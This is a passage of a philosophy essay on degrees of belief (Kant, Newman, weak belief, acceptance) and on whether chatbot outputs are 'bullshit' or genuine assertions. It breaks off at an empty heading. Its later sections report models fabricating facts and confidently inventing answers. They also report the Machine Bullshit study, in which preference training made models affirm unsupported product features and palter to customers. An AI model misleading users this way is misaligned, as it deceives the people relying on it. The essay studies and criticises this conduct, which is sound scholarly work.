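The test is weaker when people share a bias. The whole family may agree with the father about his daughter's playing, and al-Farabi had already noticed that errors last longest when everyone vouches for them. But Kant also describes a way of exposing persuasion that does not depend on agreement. If a person can explain his judgement entirely by causes in himself, without mentioning the object, he is no longer deceived, although he may still feel the pull of the illusion. If the father discovers that he praised a recording of another child because it was labelled with his daughter's name, he has reason to think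 that his opinion of her playing comes from his attachment to her rather than from what he hears. In modern terms, he has an undercutting defeater for that opinion.

Kant's other test is a bet. Some people state their views as though they could not be wrong, until someone asks them to put money on it. Kant says such a person may gladly risk one ducat but hesitate at ten (about 35 grams of gold), and notice for the first time that he could be mistaken. If he imagines staking the happiness of his whole life, he becomes very timid. Like Carneades, Kant thought people should check their views more carefully when more is at stake, and imagining a larger bet makes them do so.

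Merle points out that refusing the bet shows that a person lacks firm belief, but accepting it does not prove that he has it, since a rich man might bet ten ducats for fun. The test measures how firmly a person assents but reveals little about whether his grounds are good. The father, for example, might stake his house on his daughter. Consulting other people tests whether a person's grounds hold for anyone else.

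### Where persuasion fits

The father's persuasion and the doctor's belief are both firm, and both have insufficient objective grounds, so Kant's scheme of two kinds of sufficiency does not distinguish them. Conviction is also hard to place in this scheme. Kant first defines it by objective sufficiency, which makes it look like knowledge, but later he calls belief in God a conviction, although its objective grounds are insufficient.

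Gava (2024), in *Kant on Conviction and Persuasion*, reviews several attempts to place persuasion among Kant's kinds of assent. Leslie Stevenson groups it with opinion, as an assent that is both subjectively and objectively insufficient but that the person mistakes for an objectively sufficient one. This makes it hard to explain why persuaded people are often so confident. Andrew Chignell treats persuasion as a separate category. He distinguishes it from belief by giving "subjectively sufficient" two senses, though Kant never says that he uses the phrase in two senses: a persuaded person can cite what he takes to be good evidence, whereas a believer has practical reasons. Lawrence Pasternack suggests that persuasion is valid only for the person who holds it, while opinion, belief and knowledge are valid for others too, but Kant says in several places that belief also has only private validity.

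Gava proposes that persuasion is an "operator" rather than a grade of assent. It marks an assent as resting on a wrong assessment of one's own grounds, while conviction marks a firm assent as resting on a correct one. The doctor is convinced because he rightly sees that his reasons for assuming that the patient has consumption are practical. The father is persuaded because he wrongly thinks he has the evidence to know something.

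On this view, people can be persuaded even when they claim only to have an opinion. Gava relies on a distinction in Kant's logic between probability and verisimilitude, or seeming truth. To judge a probability, a person must compare the grounds he has with those that would make the matter certain. Someone who wins if a die shows four or less can do this, because he knows that four of the six faces favour him. With verisimilitude, he can only compare the grounds he has found on each side. If he has read three letters saying that a ship reached port and one saying that it sank, he has more grounds for its safety than against it, but he does not know how many other letters there are or what they say. He may say that it is only his opinion that the ship is probably safe, and still be persuaded, because he has overestimated what three letters can support.

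One might object that Kant discusses no cases of persuaded belief, in which someone wrongly thinks he has practical grounds, though there should be such cases if persuasion can affect any grade of assent. Gava replies that a believer regards his grounds as private and does not require anyone else to share them, so his mistake concerns only him. This is a reasonable explanation of Kant's silence, though the doctor's mistaken diagnosis would also concern the patient. Gava's account still seems better than its rivals because it explains why a persuaded person and a believer can be equally firm, and it needs only one sense of subjective sufficiency.

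### Newman on credence and degrees of assent

Newman published *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* in 1870, partly to defend people who firmly believe religious claims they cannot prove. Its chapter *Notional and Real Assent* distinguishes assent to abstractions from assent to things a person has experienced or can vividly picture. *Real Assents* gives the example of a boy who does badly at school but shows an eye for engineering once he starts work. At school he assented to the rules as notions, and now he can anticipate them or do without them.

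Newman divides notional assent into five kinds, and the first three are the most useful here. The weakest is profession, which is little more than repeating words. A man may call himself a Tory because his parents did, or adopt a philosopher's doctrines and learn the arguments for them by heart, as a careless schoolboy learns Euclid. Newman objects to people who pretend to understand a claim, but not to someone who says he doesn't understand it and accepts it on authority, since that person really does assent to the authority.

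Credence is the unreflective assent people give to most of what they hear and read. In Newman's account, people passively accept claims from any source, "warranted or not", as long as nothing on the face of the claim counts against it. They pick up such claims from newspapers, conversations with strangers, light novels and foreign travel, and they keep many of them without deciding to, as what Newman calls the furniture of the mind.

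Newman largely approves of this readiness to accept what one is told, though it sounds like gullibility. Without it, he argues, people would never acquire much general knowledge and would have little in common to talk about. He compares the result to a "gentleman's knowledge", which is enough for talking sensibly on most subjects and for following those who know more. It is superficial and can include mistakes, but he thinks that even very serious minds must be superficial about most things.

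In Newman's sense, people give a claim credence when they take it to be true without saying so. They form an opinion when they start to reflect on the claim, estimate how likely it is, and explicitly assent to its being probable. A man who reads in the paper that there was a serious fire, and turns the page, gives the report credence. If he then tells a neighbour about the fire but adds "at least, the papers say so", he may have no doubt about it, but he is declining to vouch for it. Newman denies that this qualified report expresses assent. The example suggests that people often notice how little evidence they have only when they have to vouch for a claim themselves.

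Newman disagreed with John Locke about whether assent comes in degrees. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke held that people should assent to a claim more strongly when they have better grounds for thinking it probable. He thought anyone who believed a claim more confidently than the proofs warranted did not really love truth. In *Assent considered as Unconditional*, Newman replies that Locke confused assent with inference. A person who infers a conclusion accepts it on the condition that the premises are true, and the strength of the inference varies with those premises. Assent is unconditional acceptance of the claim itself, so a person either gives it or does not.

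Newman supports this with cases in which assent does not follow inference. People continue to assent to things long after they have forgotten their reasons, and they sometimes lose a belief while the arguments for it seem as good as ever. A mathematician who has checked a long and difficult proof several times may still refuse to assent to the result until colleagues have confirmed it, although their agreement does not help him see the proof any better. Above all, when people meet an argument that is good but not good enough, they withhold assent until they can give it fully, rather than assenting in part.

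Newman also notes that Locke makes exceptions for probabilities so high that people rightly treat them as certain. Newman thinks this concedes the point, since everyone in England was sure that Great Britain is an island, though hardly anyone had anything like a proof. He says that philosophers who tell people to withhold an infinitesimal amount of assent in such cases do not do it themselves.

Newman holds that assent has no degrees, although people speak of firm and weak assent and of faith that grows. He attributes these differences to things that accompany assent, such as the emotion it arouses, the vividness of the image or how settled the habit has become. On his account, a person who says he half assents is inclined to assent, or assents one moment and not the next. Someone who thinks rain is fairly likely assents completely to the claim that rain is fairly likely.

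With this last move, Newman concedes much of what Locke wanted. If a person can assent to any degree of probability, he can proportion his opinions to the evidence, and the remaining dispute is over when he may drop "probably" and assent to the claim itself. Here Newman argues that unconditional assent without proof is too common, even among careful thinkers, to be irrational. This argument is weak, because haste and prejudice are common among careful thinkers too. But he is right that people hold many things simply as true and cannot recalculate a probability for each one whenever they act.

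### Weak belief and guessing

Newman's notion of opinion is close to what some philosophers now think belief is. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in *Belief is Weak* (2016) that the standard for properly believing something is much lower than the standard for asserting it. Many epistemologists had assumed the two standards were the same. Ordinary speech suggests they differ, since "it's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds strange, while "I believe it's raining, but I don't know that it is" does not.

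In one of their cases, the owner of a ticket in Williamson's lottery cannot properly assert that it has lost, but she can properly say that she believes it has. Suppose also that three horses in a race have chances of 45, 30 and 25 per cent. If someone asks a spectator which horse she thinks will win, she will naturally name the favourite, even though it is more likely to lose than to win. If thinking is believing, belief does not require the credence above 0.5 that Pagin associates with taking a speaker's word.

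The main objection is that this concerns the English words "think" and "believe", not the state that matters to epistemology. Philosophers wanted a concept of belief that explains what people rely on when they reason and act, and the spectator may not be relying on the favourite at all. Moritz Schulz therefore suggests defining outright belief as the strongest belief state that knowledge implies. Silva considers this clever but limited. John Turri has defended the possibility of knowledge from unreliable abilities, and if he is right, knowledge may imply only a weak belief state. Jeremy Goodman rejects the whole project in *The Myth of Full Belief*.

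Silva's own solution is to revive conviction. He argues that ordinary language already recognises being convinced as a state stronger than thinking and weaker than certainty. "I'm certain that he arrived, but I don't think that he arrived" sounds contradictory, so certainty includes thinking, and so does conviction. But a person can think that a friend will visit today without being certain, because the trains may be on strike. Silva takes the degree of a person's conviction to be roughly how strongly she is disposed to rely on the claim, and he distinguishes this from how confident she is. The lottery seems to fit this distinction, because the owner may be 99.9 per cent confident that her ticket will lose and still not treat the matter as settled. The example is not decisive, since she might keep the ticket merely because it costs her nothing.

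Ben Holguín developed the weak view in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (2022). He proposes that a person thinks whatever follows from her best guess about some question. A sensible guess does not include a less likely answer while leaving out a likelier one. In the race, the spectator can sensibly guess that the favourite will win, or more cautiously that the winner will be one of the first two in the betting. She cannot sensibly guess that it will be either the favourite or the outsider, because that leaves out the horse in between. More specific guesses are more informative but more likely to be wrong, and a good guess balances the two.

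This makes belief depend on the question. If the question is which horse will win, the spectator's best guess is the favourite. If the question is whether the favourite will win, her best guess is that it will not, since it has a 55 per cent chance of losing. She then seems to believe both that the favourite will win and that it will lose. A defender can reply that she believes each only relative to one question, and that her beliefs about any single question are consistent. This is plausible for guesses, but much less so for settled beliefs, such as that Great Britain is an island, which do not seem to change with how the question is worded. Guessing probably explains much of what people mean by "I think", but not all of belief.

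### Acceptance without belief

L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), distinguished believing a claim from accepting it. He understood belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, which people cannot normally acquire by choice. Acceptance is a policy of using a claim as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, and a person can adopt this policy whether or not she feels that the claim is true.

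A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while believing he is guilty. She plans the case, chooses witnesses and questions the police on the premise that he is innocent. She also commits herself to whatever she can see follows from it, such as that someone else's fingerprints are on the safe. Believing something does not commit a person in this way, and people often fail to believe the consequences of what they believe. Outside the case, she can use other premises, for example when deciding whether to trust her client with her money.

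The lawyer's premise governs real decisions for months, and she would be failing in her job if she abandoned it whenever she stopped concentrating. She is therefore doing more than pretending or supposing, neither of which need affect what a person does. Someone who supposes that a number is even, to see what follows, drops the supposition at the end of the proof.

Bas van Fraassen had already used a different notion of acceptance in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He held that scientists who accept a theory need to believe only that it is correct about what people can observe. They also commit to working with it, using its concepts to explain events and plan research. A physicist can accept a theory of electrons, and rely on it to predict what her instruments will show, while remaining neutral on whether electrons exist. Unlike Cohen's notion of acceptance, van Fraassen's therefore requires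 some belief.

Paul Horwich objected that there is no difference here between accepting a theory and believing it. If the physicist uses the theory to predict, explain and design experiments just as a believer would, it is unclear what more believing it could involve. One reply is that a person can use a theory that conflicts with another she believes. An engineer treats water as a continuous fluid when she calculates the flow through a pipe, although she believes it consists of molecules. She accepts the continuous-fluid description for that purpose without believing it. This shows that acceptance and belief can differ, but it does not fully answer Horwich, who was discussing a scientist who uses one theory for everything.

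Kant's doctor could accept a claim without believing it, as Arcesilaus did on Thorsrud's reading. If consumption is the most likely of five possible illnesses but has only a 40 per cent chance, the doctor can treat the patient on the premise that it is consumption without firmly assenting to anything. Acceptance also differs from conjecture, which someone puts forward to test it.

### The categories compared

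None of these philosophers discussed all four of asserting a claim, acting on it, betting on it and using it as a premise, so the last column of the table partly extends their views. Its entries for Kant's notion of persuasion follow Gava's interpretation.

| Category | What it requires | Whether it is voluntary | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing (Kant) | Firm assent on grounds that would be enough for anyone | No, the grounds compel it | Asserting, acting, betting and using as a premise |
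| Believing (Kant) | Firm assent, with awareness that the objective grounds fall short | Yes, on the reading that Silva reports | Acting for the relevant purpose and betting up to the strength of the belief, but not demanding that others agree |
| Opining (Kant) | Some objective grounds, with awareness that they are insufficient | Yes, on the same reading | Provisional use in inquiry and cautious bets, but not flat assertion |
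| Persuasion (Kant) | A wrong assessment of one's own grounds | It arises without choice, but a person can reconsider it | Nothing beyond keeping the view to oneself |
| Credence (Newman) | A claim with nothing visibly against it | No, it is spontaneous | Everyday conversation and low-risk action, but not vouching for the claim |
| Opinion (Newman) | Reflection on how probable the claim is | A person can choose to reflect, but not usually what seems probable | Asserting that the claim is probable, and betting at suitable odds |
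| Weak belief (Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre) | Enough support to favour the claim, possibly below 50 per cent | Usually not | Saying "I think so" and betting at suitable odds, but not flat assertion |
| Best guess (Holguín) | An answer to a question that does not pass over a likelier one | Partly, since a person can choose how specific to be | Saying "I think so" in answer to that question, and betting at suitable odds |
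| Acceptance (Cohen) | A policy of using the claim as a premise, with or without belief | Yes | Using as a premise and acting on it in that context, but not sincere assertion or personal bets |
| Acceptance of a theory (van Fraassen) | Belief that the theory is right about what people can observe, and a commitment to work with it | The commitment is, but the belief usually is not | Using it to predict, explain and plan research, and asserting what it implies about observable things |

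## The view that outputs are plausible text without epistemic standing

Kant and Newman described attitudes that people can take to a claim, and which one suits a chatbot's answer depends partly on what kind of thing the answer is. On the most dismissive view, the answer is text that training has made plausible, and it gives the reader no reason to believe it. Many people who hold this view call such text "bullshit", a word that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt turned into a technical term in 1986.

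The case for this view is strongest for sentences like the one about the town's 1931 charter. If the model would have produced that sentence whether or not there was a ban, the sentence is no evidence of one. Nobody consulted the charter to write it, and it isn't clear that anyone will take responsibility for it. The organiser's only reason to believe it is that it sounds right, which it would even if it were false.

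### Frankfurt on bullshit

Frankfurt uses "bullshit" to mean speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Lying is different because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to steer people away from it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town's residents that they make it wonderful. He has no idea whether this is true (the town may owe everything to its natural resources), and he does not care whether the residents believe it, as long as they think he is sincere. Even if his remark is true, it is still bullshit because of how he came to make it.

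In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that bullshitters hide their lack of interest in whether their statements are true. They speak with a purpose, such as winning an election, but the facts have no influence on that purpose. Frankfurt considered bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying, since a liar at least pays attention to the truth.

Some of Frankfurt's own examples involve no concealment. When Fania Pascal was ill, she told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein objected that she did not know how such a dog feels. She was hardly trying to deceive him about her knowledge of dogs, so it is doubtful whether bullshit requires an intention to deceive.

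### Soft and hard bullshit

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's idea to ChatGPT. They objected to calling its false outputs "hallucinations". A person who hallucinates has a perceptual experience that does not match the world, but a model does not perceive anything, and it produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. They also denied that these outputs are lies, because a liar believes that what he says is false and wants someone else to believe it.

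"ChatGPT is bullshit" defines bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his aims, and "soft" if he does not. Fisher's politician produces hard bullshit, and Pascal's remark is soft bullshit.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, which is speech produced with indifference to its truth, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths, and so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it intends to sound convincing, since its developers trained it to continue text as a person might. True sentences are often likely continuations, so ChatGPT will be right more often than chance, but human bullshitters also mix in truths to make themselves convincing. One objection is that a rock is indifferent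 to truth too. The paper replies that a rock does not produce sentences that look like statements of fact.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument for hard bullshit is more tentative. Developers select among versions of a model somewhat as nature selects among organisms, and some philosophers think that selection gives a thing purposes. If ChatGPT's purpose is to imitate a person in conversation, and if this counts as an intention, it intends to pass for something with beliefs and aims of its own. They admit that this argument depends on controversial theories of mind, and they consider only soft bullshit established.

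Both arguments rely on a claim about what ChatGPT is for. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, thinks that most critics have not answered the three philosophers on their own terms, and uses philosophical accounts of function to give such an answer. On one such account, by Larry Wright, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. By that standard, imitating people is at most one of a chatbot's functions, because developers also adjust models to give correct answers, especially in mathematics and programming, and keep them because they do. This would be true even if, as a proponent could reply, developers want correct answers only because customers pay for them. Manufacturers make accurate thermometers for the same reason, and thermometers are still for measuring temperature.

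### Whether indifference needs a mind

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan object that the comparison with human bullshitters treats models too much like people. A politician who doesn't care about the truth could have cared, but it is highly contentious whether a model could care about anything. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can reply that they mean only that models lack concern for the truth, as anything without a mind must.

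Fisher accepts this reply for the sake of argument but finds a further difficulty. Frankfurt's bullshitter says things, and philosophers usually hold that saying something requires certain intentions. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi", for example, do not say anything. If models have no intentions, they may not be speakers, in which case they cannot be indifferent to what they say.

Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting", which a machine can do without having any attitudes, as answering a request for facts with a claim without first assessing whether the claim is true. A model that simply picks probable tokens does this, but one with a suitable checking procedure does not.

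In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such incident. The output described a fall at a garden party or similar event in the summer of 1992, with photographers capturing the scene and Major emerging soaked and smiling. In November the same request produced a statement that there was no record of such a fall. Something seemed to have started checking the answers, although Fisher notes that other users could still get false accounts.

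Besides retrieval and calculators, developers can add a program that compares a model's draft answer with published sources before the user sees it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater were sceptical of connecting models to databases and other software, because a model can use them wrongly. Fisher replies that checking can stop a model from bullshitting even if some of its answers are still false. A person who repeats an error from a bad newspaper is mistaken but not bullshitting, and by the same reasoning a model can avoid bullshitting even if the sources it consults are bad.

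This is a fair answer to the charge of bullshitting, but it offers the organiser little reassurance. If the chatbot takes the ban from a carelessly written local-history page, it is no longer bullshitting in Fisher's sense, yet its answer may be no more reliable than before. Fisher also considers a model that checks its drafts and releases only those it assesses as false, which would not be bullshitting either, though nobody should believe its outputs.

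### Judging the output instead

Gunkel and Coghlan prefer to apply the word "bullshit" to what a model produces, whatever the process behind it. Wyatt develops this proposal in *Output first*. One advantage is that it can count only some outputs as bullshit, whereas Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to include every output, even the correct ones. In Wyatt's first example, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the second, Claude, another chatbot, reviews a draft paper and identifies real flaws the author had missed. The word fits the list naturally but would be a strange description of the review.

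Wyatt builds on an example from the philosopher Florian Cova. A tourist in Nice who speaks little French points at a dish on a menu, and the waiter tells him it is the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence. He orders it and gets sardines in oil. The name tracks the truth, since an experienced diner could guess what it meant, so indifference to truth is not the problem. Cova thinks that bullshit looks like an interesting contribution to an inquiry but proves much less interesting when a minimally competent person inspects it. Wyatt simplifies this to say that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it does not further any of the inquiry's aims.

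This definition gives the right results for the list and the review, but it is too broad. If the archivist carefully reads from a misprinted charter, her statement may not help the organiser's inquiry, in which case it counts as bullshit. The definition therefore does not preserve Frankfurt's distinction between an honest mistake and indifference to the truth.

Readers also learn little from Wyatt's definition until they have checked the output. The list of articles looked useful until someone searched for them. Defenders of the original argument can therefore reply that readers should care about the process, because they can know something about it before they know whether a particular output is good. This seems right for unverified outputs, though Wyatt, like Gunkel and Coghlan, is also right that the process differs between models. Some developers fine-tune their models for correctness,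 and calling those models wholly indifferent to truth is misleading.

### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a problem similar to "bullshit". They call it Epistemia, a condition in which linguistic plausibility takes the place of epistemic evaluation. The reader has an answer and feels that he knows something, without having weighed any evidence. The condition holds even if the answer is true.

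They describe seven contrasts between human judgement and model outputs, which they call grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value. People interpret whole situations, while a model cuts text into tokens. Unlike models, people also remember particular events, have goals and emotions, and face consequences when they are wrong. The other three, grounding, causality and metacognition, matter most to whether an output has any standing as evidence.

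People and models differ in grounding, because people start from what they perceive and how others behave, while models start from text. A model given a transcript containing "say that again and see what happens" may not detect the threat, which anyone in the room would hear. Some models now take images and sound as well, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that they still do not explore the world for themselves. The difference matters less for the charter, because the archivist was not in the council chamber in 1931 and also depends on a text. Her advantage is that she has the charter itself, so what she says depends on what the council enacted.

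The causality contrast is that people reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise, while models rely on correlations between words. Part of the evidence is that models did much worse on questions about unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships. This is weak evidence about models in general, because newer models may do better on the same tests. A source can also be useful without reasoning about causes, as a printed tide table is.

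The argument depends mainly on metacognition. People notice when they are unsure, and they can look something up or decline to judge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that a model has no such capacity and must always produce some output. They regard even "I'm not sure" as another piece of probable text, not a report of internal uncertainty. They describe the model as moving from token to token along a network of probabilities, with nothing in it that distinguishes true continuations from false ones. If they are right, a reader cannot expect the model to have separated its well-supported sentences from its guesses. Whether models represent their own uncertainty is an empirical question, and the evidence is less one-sided than this description suggests.

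Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that retrieval and other tools make a system more convincing without giving it more knowledge. A search engine returns documents for readers to compare, but a chatbot gives one finished answer. Their view underrates retrieval when the answer links to its sources. If the organiser can open a scan of the charter, he can judge the evidence himself, and he may find the charter faster than he would have on his own.

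The worry about readers is plausible, but the problem predates chatbots. Newman's newspaper reader, who learns of a fire and turns the page, has not weighed any evidence either. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would answer that a newspaper has reporters who can form and revise beliefs, whereas a model can't, so it is not the sort of thing that could deserve trust. But people sensibly rely on thermometers, which have no beliefs. A model's lack of beliefs rules out trusting it as one trusts a reporter, but not necessarily relying on it as an instrument.

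### The polite liar

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that training on human preferences produces confident answers even when the model has no relevant information, because raters tend to favour confident answers over admissions of ignorance. In one of DeVilling's examples, from October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. The model answered 3:47 PM, although it had no access to a clock. When the user questioned this, the next output contained an apology and a statement that the model could not know the time.

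DeVilling calls a communicative act bullshit when how firmly it asserts something depends on the impression it makes on the audience rather than on the evidence. On this account, the indifference to truth is a property of the training rewards, so a model's output can be bullshit even if no one is bullshitting, which avoids Gunkel and Coghlan's objection about minds. The name "polite liar" is misleading, however, because DeVilling denies that the model intends to deceive.

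DeVilling argues that accurate internal probabilities would not solve the problem. Suppose a model answers 50 trivia questions, assigns each answer a 70 per cent probability of being right, and gets 35 right. Its probabilities are perfect, but if every answer takes the form "The answer is X", users see nothing of the model's doubt and will be wrong 30 per cent of the time if they trust it. DeVilling therefore proposes comparing how confidently an output is worded with how well evidence supports it:

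Φ = expected confidence of the wording / expected support from evidence

A value near 1 means the wording is about as confident as the support warrants, and a much larger value means it is overconfident. DeVilling concedes that nobody has a good way to measure the support. Counting citations, for instance, might only reward longer answers.

*The Polite Liar* offers an argument with illustrations but no new data, and one of its claims is too strong. DeVilling says that truth makes no difference to the reward, but it does where raters recognise errors or a program checks the answers. DeVilling replies that even methods that reward correct reasoning steps do not reward a model for answering "I don't know". This is a good point about cases where the model lacks the information, but it does not support the general claim.

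### What preference training changed

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested the effect of preference training on indifference to truth. They compared a model's "internal belief" in a statement with whether its answer affirmed the statement. To measure the belief, they put the matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to the first token of the answer. Their Bullshit Index is

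BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between belief and answer, μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model affirmed, μ₀ is the average belief in those it denied, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it affirmed.

Suppose a model has beliefs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 in four statements. If it affirms the first two and denies the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it affirms one statement from each pair and denies the other two, the average belief is the same for affirmed and denied statements, so r is 0 and the index is 1. If it denies the first two and affirms the others, r is −1 and the index is 0. This is systematic lying, which, as Frankfurt observed, requires keeping track of the truth.

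For the main experiment, Liang and colleagues used an imaginary online shop in which a customer can see only the prices of three products. The customer wants a certain feature, such as 5G support, and asks a chatbot for help. The researchers varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product, whose listing could show that it had the feature, show that it lacked it, or leave this out. They ran 3,600 such scenarios on small Llama models, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, the answers affirmed that the product had the feature in these proportions:

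| Listing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Does not mention it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of the trained model's answers their top rating, a large improvement. The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. Because the model's internal beliefs had changed much less than its answers, Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

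This supports DeVilling's claim that rewarding satisfaction can weaken the link between information and answers. It is harder to reconcile with the more sweeping views, because the answers followed the listings fairly well before the training. The model's indifference was therefore a matter of degree and not a fixed result of predicting tokens. The internal measurements also suggest, against Quattrociocchi and colleagues, that something in the model distinguished supported claims from unsupported ones. However, the listings were in the text the model was continuing, and following them is easier than being right about a charter that nobody has supplied.

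The index measures a model's indifference to its beliefs, but it can also rise when the model affirms claims too readily, which is a different fault. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If it affirms everything above 0.5, its index is about 0.13. If it affirms everything above 0.05, its index is about 0.62, although its answers still depend entirely on its beliefs. Some of the increase that Liang and colleagues found may come from readier affirmation, since the trained model affirmed far more.

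They also counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which is using true statements to mislead. A seller palters if he mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. All four became more common in the shop after training, with paltering and unverified claims rising most. The estimated harm to customers from paltering, measured by how good their purchases were, rose from 0.49 to 0.89, while the harm from unverified claims hardly changed. After training, paltering was therefore the more harmful of the two.

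The increases were much smaller, roughly 4 to 10 per cent, in a wider set of 2,400 scenarios and on political questions. In other tests, on commercial models of the time such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, telling the models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering. Asking them to serve both a user and a company whose interests conflicted increased all four kinds.

A language model did most of the classifying. Human judges agreed very little with one another about what counted, though the model matched their majority verdict in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, and always did when at least four-fifths of them agreed. Weasel words are especially difficult to classify because they include phrases such as "studies suggest" and "may help", and DeVilling wants models to use similar qualifiers when the evidence is mixed. Such a phrase is honest unless better information is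 available, and counting phrases cannot show whether it is. The shop results are more secure because they compare answers with known facts, but they come from small models trained with one deliberately narrow reward. They show what this kind of training can do but do not measure how often today's chatbots mislead people.

### Lack of concern and lack of warrant

Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, accepts that models bullshit and asks what readers can learn from them. Landes explains that a lie is connected to the truth in a way that bullshit is not. Suppose a friend always understates how much he sleeps because he wants people to think he is an insomniac. If he claims three hours, you can infer that he slept longer. But if he has no idea how long he slept and picks three because it sounds low, you can't infer anything about how long he slept from his claim.

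This step from lack of concern to lack of warrant does not hold in general. The friend's remark is useless because his number has no connection with his sleep, not because he doesn't care. A bored tour guide may have no interest in whether his script is true, but his statements are mostly right because a careful historian wrote and checked it. A sincere astrologer cares very much about the truth, and her predictions are still worthless. Hicks, Humphries and Slater themselves allow that a bullshitter can be more accurate than chance.

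A model can similarly be indifferent and still produce sentences that depend on the facts, through what people have written, what raters recognised or what a program tested. This connection is strong for the capital of France and perhaps absent for the charter. The argument from indifference therefore removes one ground for believing outputs, the assumption that whoever produced the sentence was trying to get it right, but it does not show that outputs as such lack warrant. People normally rely on that assumption when a stranger gives them directions. Without it, the organiser needs another reason to think that answers about old charters tend to be true, and the fluency of this one is not such a reason.

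The organiser can also look for himself. Landes imagines looking, bored, at Monet's paintings of haystacks and remarking, to sound clever, that the village in the background shows both stasis and change. A companion studies the village and sees that this is true. When Landes confesses to bullshitting, she still believes it, because her belief now rests on the painting. Landes says that such matters are within our "epistemic reach", meaning that we could find them out ourselves with enough effort. Computer code that we can run and moral arguments that we can think through are often within reach. The charter is too, as long as the archivist still has it. If it had burned and no other record survived, the organiser could not find out what it said, just as someone wondering how long the friend had slept could not find that out.

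## The view that a language model asserts nothing

Some philosophers deny that a language model makes any claims, even careless ones. On their view, the chatbot's sentence about the 1931 charter only looks like an assertion, because a chatbot cannot be answerable for anything. A bullshitter, by contrast, does make claims and can be held to them. If Fisher's politician tells residents that they make their town wonderful, the residents can ask him what he means and remember his answer at the next election.

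If the chatbot asserts nothing, it takes no responsibility for the sentence, so the organiser lacks one reason to believe it. He has that reason when the archivist tells him about the ban, because she gives him her word.

### Sanctions and the thermometer

Chatbots do much of what asserters do. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that chatbots seem to ask questions, give warnings and tell stories as well as state facts, and that users mind falsehoods in statements of fact but not in stories they asked for. If a user challenges an answer, a chatbot will often give reasons for it or withdraw it. Brandom thought that asserters take on a duty to defend their claims, and chatbots at least appear to fulfil this duty.

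Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an asserter must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which roughly means that their purpose is to convey truths, and the people it talks to must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been through the first phase of training does not meet the first requirement, because the purpose of its sentences is at most to be probable. Developers may give a model a descriptive function by fine-tuning it to be correct or to keep to its sources. But Butlin and Viebahn think people still cannot sanction such a model, and therefore that it asserts nothing either.

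As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, people can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and raters' judgements shape a model's later answers. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a model. A model would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, before anything could be bad for it. The archivist, by contrast, would be embarrassed to get the charter wrong and might lose her job if she did so often.

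Butlin and Viebahn consider the objection that developers already correct models, retrain them and withdraw the bad ones. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. People keep track of its accuracy and their complaints lead to corrections, but nobody would say that they had punished it or that it had been making assertions. Retraining a model seems to be the same kind of process on a much larger scale.

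Williams and Bayne think that the thermometer is unconvincing as an asserter mostly because it cannot explain its readings, switch from reporting to joking, or understand what it displays. Adding these abilities one by one would make it less obvious that the thermometer was asserting nothing. They therefore call chatbots "proto-asserters" and compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She has only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and those only partly. In earlier work on machine speech, Green and Michel doubted that speech acts come in degrees, since a person either makes a bet or does not.

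The abilities behind assertion plausibly come in degrees, but this does not help the organiser much. A parent who hears "zoo!" relies largely on what she already knows, such as that the nursery had planned a trip, and she would not take the toddler's word about a charter. Retraining doesn't help the organiser much either. It can make a model more accurate, which is a reason to rely on it, but it only corrects errors that someone has noticed, and perhaps nobody will ever notice this error. Withdrawing a model hurts the company that sells it, so the company is a better candidate for sanctions than the model.

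### Speaking through a model

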